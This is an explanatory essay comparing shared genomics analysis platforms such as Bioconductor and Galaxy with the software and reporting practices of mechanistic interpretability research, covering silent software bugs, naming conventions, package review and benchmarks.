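# What Shared Computational Platforms in Genomics Suggest for Building Interpretability as a Field

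## Shared analysis platforms in genomics and the state of interpretability research

Genomics is the study of an organism's genome, which is all of its DNA, and how its cells use it. Its instruments produce far more data than anyone can read by eye, so nearly every finding depends on software. Genomics researchers have built much of that software together over about thirty years. An analysis platform is the software, data and rules that a research community shares to analyse its data, together with the people who maintain them.

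Interpretability research, a younger field than genomics, studies how trained neural networks compute. Like genomics, it starts from huge tables of numbers that mean little until software has processed them. Several interpretability researchers now argue that their field needs shared arrangements like those in genomics. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the rules that microarray researchers in genomics published in 2001 as one precedent for a reporting standard, which is an agreed list of what a paper must disclose so that others can check it. Genomics has a long enough record to show which of these arrangements helped and which did harm.

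### What genomics measures

DNA is a long molecule that carries instructions in four chemical letters, which DNA sequencing reads. Humans have 20,000 to 25,000 genes, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). To use a gene, a cell copies it into a related molecule, RNA, and the amount of RNA it makes from that gene is the gene's expression. A skin cell and a brain cell have nearly the same DNA but very different RNA, as NHGRI's *RNA-seq (RNA Sequencing)* explains, so expression indicates what a cell is doing at the moment.

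Before RNA sequencing, researchers measured the expression of thousands of genes at once with microarrays, which are chips with thousands to millions of short DNA fragments fixed to their surface. Researchers copy a sample's RNA into DNA, wash it over the chip, and record which fragments it binds to. According to *The evolution of next-generation sequencing technologies*, the chip's designers must already know the organism's genome. RNA sequencing replaces the chip with a machine that reads millions of fragments of the copied DNA, and researchers then work out which genes the fragments came from.

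Both methods usually start from a piece of tissue and return an average over all its cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing tags each cell's RNA to produce separate profiles for thousands of cells, which reveals small groups that an average would hide.

### From raw reads to a finding

An RNA sequencing machine outputs a very large file of short strings of letters, called reads. Before researchers can use the reads to draw conclusions about a gene, software has to find where each read fits on a reference genome (a standard human sequence that serves as a map), look up which gene lies there, count the reads for each gene, and correct the counts so that samples are comparable. For each step, researchers have to choose among competing programs, then choose a version and settings. A workflow is a fixed sequence of these steps that researchers can save, share and run again.

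Arora, Pattwell and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in estimated gene expression among commonly used RNA-seq pipelines*, measured how much these choices matter. They collected expression values for 4,800 tumour samples processed by five leading workflows and 1,890 normal samples processed by four. Each workflow started from the same raw reads, so any disagreement had to come from the processing. They called a gene discordant if, in at least 1% of samples, one workflow put its expression above 32 units and another put it below 8. Of 16,738 genes, 2,068 (about 12%) were discordant, and 784 of those have links to disease.

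The agreement on the other 88% of genes depends on that fourfold threshold. At a twofold difference, more than half of the genes in the tumour data were discordant. The disagreement also affected conclusions. When Arora and colleagues compared subtypes of three cancers, between 17% and 47% of the genes that appeared to differ did so under only some of the five workflows. They found that the workflows disagreed because competent groups had made different, defensible choices, not because anyone had blundered.

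For example, in some tumour samples the gene U2AF1 appears almost silent under one workflow and highly active under another. U2AF1 is often mutated in patients with myelodysplastic syndrome, a blood disorder, and it has also caused problems in DNA sequencing. *Failure to Detect Mutations in U2AF1* describes 38 patients with myelodysplastic syndrome or a related disease, of whom nearly 10% were expected to have a U2AF1 mutation, but only two did. The shortfall could be chance in so small a group, but the gene had a median of only 130 usable reads at each position, compared with 1,337 across all the genes tested, which revealed the problem.

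The cause was a change in GRCh38, a widely used version of the reference genome. Most reads from that region had a mapping quality of zero, the score that software gives a read when it cannot tell which of several places the read belongs to. GRCh38 has a known fault that produces this: *FixItFelix* counts 1.2 million letters in regions that appear in it more often than they should. So an error in a shared map hid mutations that were present in the patients' samples. (Whether it also explains the disagreement over U2AF1's expression is a guess. Arora and colleagues think that most such disagreements have several causes.)

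In *A field guide to cultivating computational biology*, Way, Greene and colleagues estimate that analysis often takes at least as much time and effort as producing the data at the bench. They add that scientists undervalue software, so it ends up poorly maintained.

Genomics and its neighbouring fields responded in several ways over three decades. CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes, first ran in 1994. Bioconductor, a collection of reviewed software packages, began in 2001 as microarray data accumulated, and had its first stable release in 2002 (Giorgi, Ceraolo and Mercatelli, 2022, *The R Language*). The microarray reporting rules also date from 2001. Galaxy, a hosted workbench that records every step of an analysis, followed in 2005. In 2006 the MAQC project published its first comparison of microarrays on reference samples. That same year, a group at Duke University published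 the first of several cancer signatures that it later had to retract. Genome in a Bottle, which supplies DNA with known variants, started in 2012. The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest in predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, opened in 2025. Throughout this period, many researchers kept using outdated tools and old default settings.

### What interpretability researchers do

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of numbers set during training. Developers design the training but mostly do not know what procedure the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure from the network's internal parts and computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each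 part does, and test the hypothesis.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the field's techniques for non-experts, has a convenient example. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model continues with "Paris". Given "The Colosseum is in", it continues with "Rome". On the way to each answer the model computes a list of numbers at every layer and every position in the text. Each such list is an activation. Some of these activations must hold the information that separates the two answers, and activation patching is a way to find them:

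1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and note the answer.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. If nothing changes, the information is elsewhere. Researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

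They also need a number for "shifts towards". A common choice is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose (the figures are invented) that this difference is 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 for the Colosseum prompt, and 2 after the patch. Then

recovery = (patched − Colosseum) / (Eiffel − Colosseum) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75

and the patch has closed three quarters of the gap.

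A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. Here it might be the few components that carry the landmark's identity to the end of the sentence and turn it into a city. To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with activations from the other prompt and check whether the model still outputs "Paris". They also disable the circuit and check whether the model stops doing so. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and it is seldom perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, reports that the typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

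Single neurons make poor units for this work because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to rewrite an activation as a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that people can label each feature. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a researcher might hope to find an active feature for French landmarks. Training rewards both an accurate copy of the activation and a small number of active features, and the researcher sets the balance between them. In a poorly tuned SAE, as much as half of the dictionary may almost never become active.

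As with the RNA reads, somebody has to choose, and the choice can change the finding. According to Lan and colleagues, switching from raw scores to probabilities can reverse the ranking of the components that matter. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for the technique. Lan and colleagues' formula for it measures how much of a behaviour a patch restores, while the one in the survey by Barez and colleagues measures how much a patch destroys. Both measures are reasonable, but they need not agree.

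### What makes a science cumulative

Researchers in almost any field will call it cumulative, so it helps to define the word by what an outsider could observe. In a cumulative science, researchers reuse earlier results, find errors and get the corrections to the people who relied on the faulty work, and compare methods by common standards.

The statistician David Donoho has a similar list of ingredients, which *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) summarises as accessible data, workflows that others can re-execute, and shared challenge problems with explicit criteria. According to the same paper, shared data alone is not enough. Research on predicting deaths in hospital had shared data, but studies differed so much in which patients they included and how they defined the task that their results were hard to compare.

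The study by Arora and colleagues meets all three conditions, even though it found that the workflows disagreed. They could reuse other groups' results because those groups had processed the same samples and released the output. If each group had processed only its own samples, nobody would have noticed the disagreement. Arora and colleagues also identified the discordant genes and published the list. They had to convert the values to a common unit before comparing them, because in the original units, differences between workflows accounted for more than half of the variation in the data.

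Interpretability has a partly similar case. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how neural networks learn group operations, a generalisation of ordinary arithmetic. In 2024 Stander and colleagues proposed a different explanation. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and fitted them into a broader one. Lan and colleagues treat the episode as a warning, since two peer-reviewed papers contradicted each other and their methods left no way to compare them. Barez and colleagues treat it more as the normal revision of a theory. The error was corrected, which is somewhat reassuring, but the correction took a third paper, written because one group happened to take an interest.

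### The complaint about evaluation and reporting

Barez and colleagues give the fullest version of the current complaint, which is that interpretability methods use incompatible metrics. Researchers judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately and sparsely it reconstructs activations, a circuit by its faithfulness, and a steering vector (a direction added to activations to change behaviour) by the change it produces. All three can be used to steer a model, but these scores do not show which steers it best.

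The survey's other criticisms concern what goes into papers. Researchers pick examples where their method works and may leave out failures. They skip comparisons with simple alternatives, such as random activations or plain behavioural tests, and under-report how far a result depends on settings and random seeds. They put more effort into showing that people can understand an explanation than into showing that it matches the model. Barez and colleagues do not expect the field to become "a cumulative scientific discipline" without shared protocols, reporting practices and benchmarks (fixed tasks, datasets and scores for comparing methods). They propose five dimensions of evaluation as a start.

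Other papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) observes that new methods in mainstream machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability faces no such pressure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None passes all three, and SAEs fail on reproducibility. These sources are not entirely independent, because Fazl Barez is an author of the survey and of the papers by Orgad and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues.

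The field also has benchmarks, though none is widely accepted. MIB tests methods for finding circuits, SAEBench tests SAEs, and AxBench tests steering. AxBench produced a useful negative result, which was that prompting or fine-tuning a model often steered it better than interpretability methods did. There are reasons to be cautious about imposing standards. Lan and colleagues believe that a free-form start was good for the field, and they want guidelines to stay open to revision so that early assumptions do not get locked in. Barez and colleagues leave open whether there is an objective ground truth for scoring explanations of a network.

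### Three questions for each case

A call for standards leaves open who should write them and what happens when people ignore them. Genomics has tried several approaches, which differ on three questions.

- Who decides? Somebody chooses which packages a platform accepts, which data format everyone uses, and what a program does when the user leaves a setting alone. That may be a core team, a journal, a funder, or whoever wrote the first popular tool.
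- Who checks? It could be reviewers before publication, automatic tests every night, outside statisticians with time on their hands, or nobody.
- How do researchers compare methods? It matters which data and score they use, who picked them, and whether the participants could see the answers in advance.

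## Bioconductor: reviewed packages and common data formats

Bioconductor's packages are free and mostly written in R, a programming language for statistics. A package is a unit of software that one group writes and others install. Carey (2025) writes in *Bioconductor* that the collection grew from 15 packages for microarrays in 2002 to about 3,000, from more than 1,000 developers. The total depends on what one counts. Su, Carey and colleagues (2019), in *BiocPkgTools*, counted 1,741 analysis packages in 2019. The April 2026 release from Bioconductor (2026) has 2,418, plus 1,365 packages of data and reference information.

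Bioconductor's founders hoped to replace the habit of writing code for one question about one dataset, which left the next researcher with a similar question to start from nothing (Gentleman, Carey and colleagues, *Bioconductor*, 2004). They therefore spent much of their first two years on common data structures and rules for packages. A core team still runs the servers and writes the essential packages, while researchers elsewhere write most of the others. A technical advisory board and a community advisory board guide the project.

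### A table that keeps its labels

An expression study produces a table of numbers with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. It also needs a table of facts about the samples, such as which patients received a drug. If a researcher keeps the two tables in separate files and sorts the samples by date in only one, treated patients end up with the labels of untreated ones, and every later calculation still runs.

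Gentleman and colleagues prevented this with exprSet, a data class that bound the two tables together. A data class is a fixed format with its own rules and functions. They describe exprSet as a contract under which `exprs(x)[i,j]` returns the expression of gene i in sample j for any exprSet `x`, whether the numbers are in the computer's memory or in a distant database. A package that reads a new type of chip only has to produce an exprSet, and a statistical test only has to accept one. In a hypothetical case with 5 types of chip and 10 tests, developers would write 15 pieces of code instead of 50 converters.

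The current counterpart is SummarizedExperiment, which holds any table of features by samples, including counts from RNA sequencing. DESeq2, a popular package for finding genes whose expression differs between groups, builds on it. Bioconductor generally turns down packages that do not work with the common classes, and authors must justify any new class they introduce.

The contract specifies where a value is stored but not how it was calculated, so the five workflows that Arora and colleagues compared could each have produced a valid SummarizedExperiment with a different value for U2AF1.

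### From submission to release

Soneson, Shepherd and colleagues (2025), in *Eleven quick tips for writing a Bioconductor package*, describe how a package gets in:

1. The author opens a public thread on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and links to the package.
2. The core team decides whether the package is within Bioconductor's scope.
3. The build system, a set of dedicated computers, installs the package and runs automatic checks. Review normally waits until these produce no errors or warnings.
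4. A reviewer from the core team, or a trained volunteer, reads the package and posts comments in the same thread. The author revises it until the reviewer is satisfied.
5. The package enters the development branch and reaches most users at the next release.

The review process filters out software that nobody else can install or understand. It typically takes two to six weeks, according to Bioconductor's submission rules, though Soneson and colleagues allow a few months. Bioconductor's *Review Expectations* puts the reviewer's own time at 30 to 90 minutes for an average package. Volunteer reviewers must already have a package in the collection, and they do at least one review alongside an experienced reviewer before working alone.

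Bioconductor keeps accepted packages in two branches, a release branch for analysis and a development branch for new features. Every six months the development branch becomes the new release. Between releases, authors may fix serious bugs in the release branch but may not add features or redesign anything. A biologist halfway through a project can therefore install a fix without finding that a function now behaves differently. Each release is tied to a particular version of R, and the core team tests all the packages together.

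Packages may depend only on other software in Bioconductor or CRAN, the main public archive of R packages. An author cannot build on code in a colleague's personal GitHub repository, which the colleague could rename or delete at any time.

Documentation has to run as well. Each package needs at least one vignette, a worked analysis that mixes explanation with live code. The build system runs all vignettes and examples about once a day for the development branch and twice a week for the release branch, so outdated instructions that no longer work produce an error. Because a vignette usually calls several packages, running it also shows when a change in one has broken another. Su and colleagues printed a summary of the build reports for version 3.9, from 2019. Of 5,155 entries at the checking stage, 57 were errors and 811 were warnings. Without the build system, users would have had to find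 many of these themselves.

### Old bugs, absent maintainers and unknown users

Carey, who also worked on the 2004 paper, openly acknowledges that these rules have shortcomings. When a new release comes out, the project permanently freezes the previous one, including its bugs. This lets someone repeat a 2019 analysis exactly using the 2019 packages, but it also reproduces any errors those bugs caused. Somebody still has to tell the people who relied on a faulty result that it needs correcting.

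The limits on dependencies are also looser than they seem. CRAN has no fixed release timetable, so a sudden change to one CRAN package can cause failures across Bioconductor. More recently, Bioconductor has allowed packages to depend on Python software, and Carey expects this to break far more chains of dependencies.

Authors also change jobs or lose interest. Under its *Package End of Life Policy*, Bioconductor puts a public warning on a package that keeps failing its checks or whose maintainer stops answering, and removes it after about six months. Someone else can adopt the package in the meantime, because authors agree when they submit it that Bioconductor may hand over its name. *List of Deprecated Packages for Bioc3.18* (Kern, June 2023) named 18 software packages whose maintainers had not responded to several attempts to contact them. One was baySeq, which tests for differences in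 expression. Carey wrote in 2025 that there was still no established way to identify a package that nobody maintains. The April 2026 release includes a partial remedy, an application that emails every maintainer once a year and records whether the address still works.

Carey's remaining complaints are about what the project does not measure. It handles the coverage and rigour of tests informally. It counts downloads and citations, but these do not show which functions people rely on or where a bug would do the most harm. For example, Su and colleagues report that the ABarray package had 150 downloads from 117 internet addresses in January 2018, but these figures do not show how many people used it or for what.

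All of this costs money. Doyle and the Bioconductor Core Developer Team (2025) reported in *Bioconductor Notes, December 2025* that a grant from the US National Institutes of Health covered core development through 2025, with further support from other funders and companies. The agenda in Bioconductor's April 2026 board minutes (Bioconductor, 2026) includes an update on funding and the move of the daily builds to R-universe, an outside build service. Bioconductor put out that month's release while it had no working daily builds for Windows, although it committed at its founding to support all major operating systems. It planned to test Windows versions from R-universe instead. Bioconductor now asks researchers planning projects to say early if the work will need the core team or its servers.

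### What reviewers do not check

Reviewers use Bioconductor's long *Package Review Checklist*, which requires that the compressed package be no larger than 10 megabytes, that the main check finish within 10 minutes, and that every function open to users have a manual page with an example that runs. Some items cover very fine points of R style, but none covers whether the statistical method is valid.

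This is deliberate. *Review Expectations* tells reviewers to concentrate on ease of use, documentation, well-written code and compatibility with other packages. Reviewers should not hand a package to someone else just because they lack expertise in its subject, though they may invite an expert to comment. "Correctness" also has a narrow meaning here, since the rules under that heading in Bioconductor's development guidelines begin with passing the automatic checks. Su and colleagues accurately call the process a "technical review".

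A package could pass review even if its statistics are wrong. Suppose a package compares 20,000 genes between two groups of patients and reports those whose difference would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if no gene really differs, it will report about 1,000 of them. Such packages apply a correction for this, but corrections rest on assumptions about the data, and suppose that this one fails for human tumours. The package would still pass if it accepted a SummarizedExperiment, returned a neat table and had an excellent vignette. To find the fault, somebody would have to shuffle the patients' labels, so that no true difference remained, and count how many genes the package still reported. The checklist doesn't require this test, and a reviewer with 90 minutes is unlikely to devise one.

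The rules for removing packages have the same gap. Bioconductor can remove a package that fails to build or whose maintainer can't be reached, and maintainers may retire a package that a better one has replaced. But no rule covers a package that builds successfully every night and gives misleading results.

There is a good argument for dividing the work this way. Carey cites a review by Felderer and colleagues, who point out that checking research software is often a scientific task that requires postdoctoral expertise in the particular subject. A general pool of volunteers cannot supply that expertise for 2,400 packages, so scrutiny of methods happens in journals and at meetings instead. In December 2025 Bioconductor started a seminar series suggested by its founder, Robert Gentleman. The first session was about a *Nature Methods* paper that found deep learning did not yet beat simple linear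 models at predicting the effects of genetic changes.

Users may mistake a package's acceptance into Bioconductor for an endorsement of its method. In *Learning and teaching biological data science in the Bioconductor community*, Drnevich, Tan and colleagues (2025) write that Bioconductor "ensures reliability and robustness of its packages" through its daily checks. This is true of the software, but readers can easily take it as a claim about the science. Users who don't know the theory behind an analysis are the least able to notice a bad method, and some people who came to workshops run by Drnevich, Tan and colleagues could already analyse data but said they did not know the theory, including the statistical models for differences in expression.

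### The same problem inside a language model

Interpretability researchers also need common names for the parts of their data. Most open language models run on Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face, and each family of models in it has its own internal names. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while LLaMA's are at `model.model.layers`. The layers do much the same job, but a script written for one model stops with an error on the other, so the mismatch is inconvenient but easy to notice.

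For several years researchers had two main ways around it. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, rebuilt each model in a common design, so that every model had the same hook points, which are named places where a researcher can read or change activations. NNsight, from Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, wraps Hugging Face's original code, so it runs exactly the model that the developers released, but the researcher has to use Hugging Face's names. It can also send large experiments to remote machines through a service called NDIF.

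Rebuilding a model can introduce small errors. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes a test on Mixtral, a model that sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. The rebuilt version's output scores differed from the original's, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is tiny compared with the gap of 4 between "Paris" and "Rome" in the earlier example, but even a tiny error can send a piece of text to a different sub-network, and the error then grows. Rebuilding models was also slow, and requests for new ones accumulated.

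In April 2026 Larson announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that the library was changing its approach and would now wrap Hugging Face's models too, using a small adapter for each design to supply the common names. Its coverage grew from about two dozen model families at version 2.0 to 48 designs. Gentleman and colleagues had argued for the same policy in 2004. They reasoned that good software is hard to write and that well-used software tends to have fewer bugs, so it is better to connect to other people's code than to imitate it. They wrote their own basic package for handling networks but connected it to two existing libraries for the algorithms and the drawing.

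The new version also stopped adjusting a model's weights on loading by default. The old version folded some weights together and centred others, which makes certain analyses easier. The new one does this only if the researcher asks for it. The TransformerLens migration guide lists this as the biggest change in behaviour, because activations from the two versions can differ even when the model and the prompt are the same. Readers of a paper that uses TransformerLens therefore need to know both the version and this setting.

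Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, offers another solution, a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames the parts of more than 50 models to one scheme. The names for a single place, the input to a model's first layer (number 0), now look like this:

| Software | Name for the input to the first layer |
|---|---|
| NNsight with GPT-2 | `model.transformer.h[0].input` |
| NNsight with LLaMA | `model.model.layers[0].input` |
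| nnterp | `model.layers_input[0]` |
| TransformerLens, old name | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |
| TransformerLens, new name | `blocks.0.hook_in` |

Each interpretability project uses consistent names internally, but a researcher who moves between projects still has to translate. Bioconductor can insist on SummarizedExperiment because authors want their packages in the collection, and nobody in interpretability has comparable leverage.

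### A bug without an error message

Different names at least cause visible failures, but Dumas reports that a change in Transformers caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Before version 4.54, a layer in the Llama and Qwen models returned its activations inside a tuple (a short list), so researchers wrote "item 0" to extract them. From version 4.54, the layers returned the activations directly, so "item 0" still ran but selected something different.

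Dumas gives no example, but suppose a researcher runs 8 prompts of 10 words through a model that computes 4,096 numbers for each word. To test whether a layer matters at the final word, the researcher's script takes item 0 of the layer's output and sets the last entry along the second dimension to zero.

- Under the old version, item 0 is the whole block of 8 prompts by 10 words by 4,096 numbers. The second dimension is the words, so the script switches off the final word in all 8 prompts, as the researcher intended.
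- Under the new version, item 0 is only the first prompt, 10 words by 4,096 numbers. The second dimension is now the numbers. The script switches off one number out of 4,096 at each word of one prompt and does nothing to the other seven.

Neither version produces an error. With the new version, the model's answers would probably barely change, and the researcher might well report that the layer plays no part in the behaviour.

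nnterp runs tests every time it loads a model. They check that the activations have the expected shape, that a model's attention weights (how much it draws on each earlier word) add up to 1, that changing an activation changes the output, and that skipping a layer keeps the order of cause and effect intact. Dumas says that these tests caught the version 4.54 problem on the first day. They also come with the package, so researchers can run them on models of their own. Dumas presents them as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may survive, especially in the code that reads attention weights, which depends on the names of variables deep inside Hugging Face's software.

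A stricter test is to run the same model in different software and compare the numbers. Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, released a package called interp-engine on August 31, 2026. It has 34 standard hook points that apply to models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. In the launch announcement, *Introducing*, Lin (2026) reports checking more than 50 models against other interpretability software and Hugging Face's software. The comparison found several incorrect outputs in other packages, which Neuronpedia helped fix.

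Lin does not name the packages or the errors, so a researcher who used one of the packages last year cannot tell from the announcement whether to recheck an old result. The software has been corrected, but papers that relied on it may not have been. Anyone can repeat the checks, though, because the comparison scripts are public.

### What a Bioconductor-style review would have caught

A single review before publication would not have prevented the problem with version 4.54, because the affected code was correct when it was written. A later change in software that its developers did not control introduced the fault. Much of the affected code was probably in scripts for individual experiments, which Bioconductor does not review either.

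Daily builds would have come closer to catching the problem, since they would have rerun every package's examples against the new version of Transformers. But they mostly detect crashes, and this code ran. Only a test that compares the result with a known value would have failed. Soneson and colleagues strongly recommend such tests, and the checklist includes them, but Carey admits that the project is informal about their quality. Six-month releases would have helped only if they had also held Transformers at a fixed version, which Bioconductor does not manage to do with CRAN packages.

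The shared data class would probably have helped most. In nnterp, `model.layers_output[5]` always returns the activations themselves, whatever Hugging Face wraps them in, much as `exprs(x)` always returned a table of expression values. If all the affected scripts had used a command like this, a single repair to it would have fixed them. The developers of R also test new features of the language against Bioconductor's packages, a check that no reviewer could replace. The equivalent for interpretability would be for Hugging Face to run the tests from nnterp and TransformerLens before each release of Transformers.

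Code review would have been a poor way to find the incorrect outputs that Lin reports, because a volunteer who reads code for an hour is unlikely to notice that a rebuilt model is off in the third decimal place. Interpretability has an advantage over genomics here. Nobody knows the true expression of U2AF1 in a tumour, but anyone with an open model and enough computing power can run the original and compare its activations with the rebuilt version's. TransformerLens now makes this comparison for every new adapter and publishes which models have passed. Larson is also working on a tool that will use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the adapters. Once AI writes much of the code, comparing outputs will probably be more useful than reading the code.

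Bioconductor's rules on abandoned packages would also have been useful when TransformerLens changed lead maintainers. Larson, the current lead, took over in February 2026 from a former colleague who needed to step back. An appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, had earlier sought $10,000 for that colleague's work on the new version. The handover went well, but it depended on one maintainer happening to know a willing software engineer. Under Bioconductor's policy, the search for a successor starts with a public notice to other developers.

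Agreement between packages does not determine what the activations mean. For example, Lan and colleagues warn about the choice between raw scores and probabilities. Well-documented functions with working examples could calculate either one, and TransformerLens, nnterp and interp-engine could all supply those functions with identical activations. A Bioconductor reviewer would accept both functions, but the researcher would still have to choose between them.

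## Galaxy: a hosted workbench that records every step

Galaxy is free, open-source software that biologists use through a web browser. They pick programs from a menu, and a server runs the programs on shared computers. They don't have to install R or write code, as they would to use a Bioconductor package. Large public servers operate in the United States, Europe and Australia, and a university can install its own. Galaxy stores the provenance of each result, the record of the data, tool versions and settings that produced it.

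### One analysis from upload to shared workflow

Suppose that a biologist has RNA reads from three mice that received a drug and three that did not, and wants to know which genes changed their expression. The work might go like this:

| What the biologist does | What Galaxy stores |
|---|---|
| Uploads six files of reads | Six numbered datasets in a "history", with the format of each |
| Chooses an alignment program, a reference genome and settings on a web form | The program's version, the genome, every setting (including those left alone) and the datasets that went in |
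| Counts the reads for each gene | The same details for the counting program, and six new tables |
| Runs DESeq2 to compare the two groups | The same details, and which samples the biologist put in each group |
| Turns the history into a workflow | The programs, versions, settings and connections, with empty slots for new data |
| Shares the history and the workflow | Links through which a colleague can inspect every step and run it on other mice |

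Each program writes a new dataset instead of overwriting the old ones, so the biologist can trace the final list of genes back to the six uploads. Failed runs also stay in the history unless the biologist deletes them, whereas people who work with a folder of scripts tend to keep only the version that worked.

Some mistakes are easy to notice because they make a program fail. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user whose mapping program kept failing because Galaxy had not recognised the uploaded files as sequencing reads. Uploading them again solved the problem. But if a biologist put a treated mouse in the untreated group, Galaxy would complete the wrong analysis and record every step.

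Provenance is most useful when somebody discovers a fault years later. One example is the fault in the GRCh38 reference genome that hid mutations in U2AF1. Galaxy would have run an analysis on the faulty reference without any warning, but its history would record which reference was used. A researcher who later heard about the fault could then find the affected results and rerun those analyses on a corrected reference, while someone with only an old results file would have to guess whether it was affected.

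### Who supplies the tools, workflows and lessons

Most programs on Galaxy's menu started as command-line tools, which people run by typing commands. To add one to Galaxy, a developer writes a wrapper, a file that defines the web form and turns the biologist's choices into a command. Developers publish wrappers in a public repository called the ToolShed, and each server's administrators choose which to install. A program called planemo checks that a wrapper follows the rules and runs its tests.

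Cumbo, Joshi and Blankenberg (2026), in *An Automatic Pipeline for the Integration of Python-Based Tools into the Galaxy*, analysed more than 10,000 wrappers in the ToolShed. They write that new tools can take months or even years to reach Galaxy users, because whoever writes the wrapper has to know both the tool and Galaxy's file format. They don't measure the delay, but their test case gives an idea of the work involved, because anvi'o is a genomics platform made up of hundreds of separate programs. Their software generated wrappers for all of them from the programs' own descriptions of their options.

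Biologists need to know which tools to use and in what order, and a menu of tools does not show this. A community group called the Intergalactic Workflow Commission therefore curates and tests whole workflows. Bioconductor's review of single packages does not cover workflows, but Arora and colleagues' five workflows show why they are worth checking, since the choices in them were competent but conflicted with one another. Another group, the Galaxy Training Network, produces tutorials, slides and videos. The tools and the lessons often develop together. For instance, one contributor proposed a tool for counting the genes in an annotated genome partly because a tutorial needed it.

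A beginner can learn an analysis from a tutorial and then run it on real data with the same tools. This is an efficient way to spread good practice, though beginners would pick up a tutorial's poorly chosen settings just as easily.

### How much work the upkeep takes

Alam and colleagues studied how the Galaxy community maintains all this. In May 2026 they collected the public records of 340 active code repositories from the Galaxy project and its European and Australian servers, along with the discussions on Galaxy's help forum. They kept the 11,762 issues (bug reports and requests), 52,203 pull requests (proposed changes to code or documents) and 6,235 forum discussions created by the end of March. They used software to sort these by topic, checked the topics by hand, and measured how many were resolved and how fast.

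| Type of record | Outcome | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | 66% closed | 15 days |
| Pull request | 86% merged into the code | 7 hours |
| Forum discussion | 53% have an accepted answer | 27 hours |

Some waits were much longer than the medians. A tenth of the closed issues took more than 496 days to close, and a third of all issues were still open. The forum figure may be too pessimistic, because users can easily forget to mark a good answer as accepted.

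Much of the work is routine. Bots wrote about 10% of the pull requests, for example to update a read-trimming program's wrapper from version 4.6 to 4.7. About 29% of pull requests mention testing, and 23% mention training or documentation. Only 9% had a requested reviewer. Colleagues can review a change without a formal request, so this figure doesn't measure how much review the other 91% received, but a median of seven hours leaves little time for it.

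The most worrying result is how few links connect the forum with the code repositories. Alam and colleagues found 16,426 explicit links among all these records, but only 294 were of this kind, so a biologist who reports a strange result on the forum may never hear that a developer has fixed the cause. The true number of links is probably higher, since the count for the repositories covers titles and opening texts but not later comments. Still, some links are clearly missing. A search for unlinked records with similar wording found 748 possible matches between the forum and the repositories. Two of the researchers read 238 of these and judged that 55 were closely related, which would suggest about 170 missing links overall.

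### What users gain and what it costs them

Cumbo and colleagues put the number of Galaxy users in the tens of thousands, and many of them could not otherwise run these analyses. Galaxy also records their work automatically, which is probably the only way to get such records from busy people.

One drawback is that default settings can go unexamined. The web form comes already filled in, so a biologist can run an analysis without knowing what half of the settings do. The history lists default and carefully chosen values in the same way, so a later reader can't tell which settings the biologist thought about. One forum user asked whether Kraken2, a program that identifies microbes from their DNA, filters out poor-quality reads first. Another had summarised the same sequences with three reference databases and asked why the totals differed. Users who accept the first total they get don't post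 about it, so forum posts don't measure how often defaults go unexamined.

Users also depend on central servers. One user reported that alignment jobs had waited almost 24 hours to start. Another's analysis failed because a file was missing from the server's reference data, which users cannot restore themselves. Storage limits push people to delete old datasets, so a history may describe data that no longer exists. The public servers are free to use and have been funded largely by research grants. Galaxy reduces the risk of depending on one server by having several servers and open code, so users can move a workflow if a server closes.

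Finally, a saved workflow can stop working, even when the record of the original analysis is complete. Earlier research that Alam and colleagues cite found that people had trouble reusing Galaxy workflows when tools had changed or disappeared, or when the workflow was incomplete or would not load.

Biologists who write their own scripts also leave default settings unchecked and run into broken software, and they often have no record to help them find the problem. Galaxy may make unchecked defaults more common by opening the tools to people with less training, but I think dependence on servers is the only drawback that Galaxy itself creates. For most users, the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

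### NDIF: sending the experiment to the model

In interpretability, the bulky object is usually the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), spread over several machines. Its survey of 184 interpretability papers found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. More capable open models existed, but few researchers had the hardware and engineering to study them.

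The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University, keeps large open models loaded and lets researchers send experiments to them. Researchers write an experiment on a laptop with the NNsight library, which turns it into an intervention graph that describes the experiment independently of the machine that will run it.

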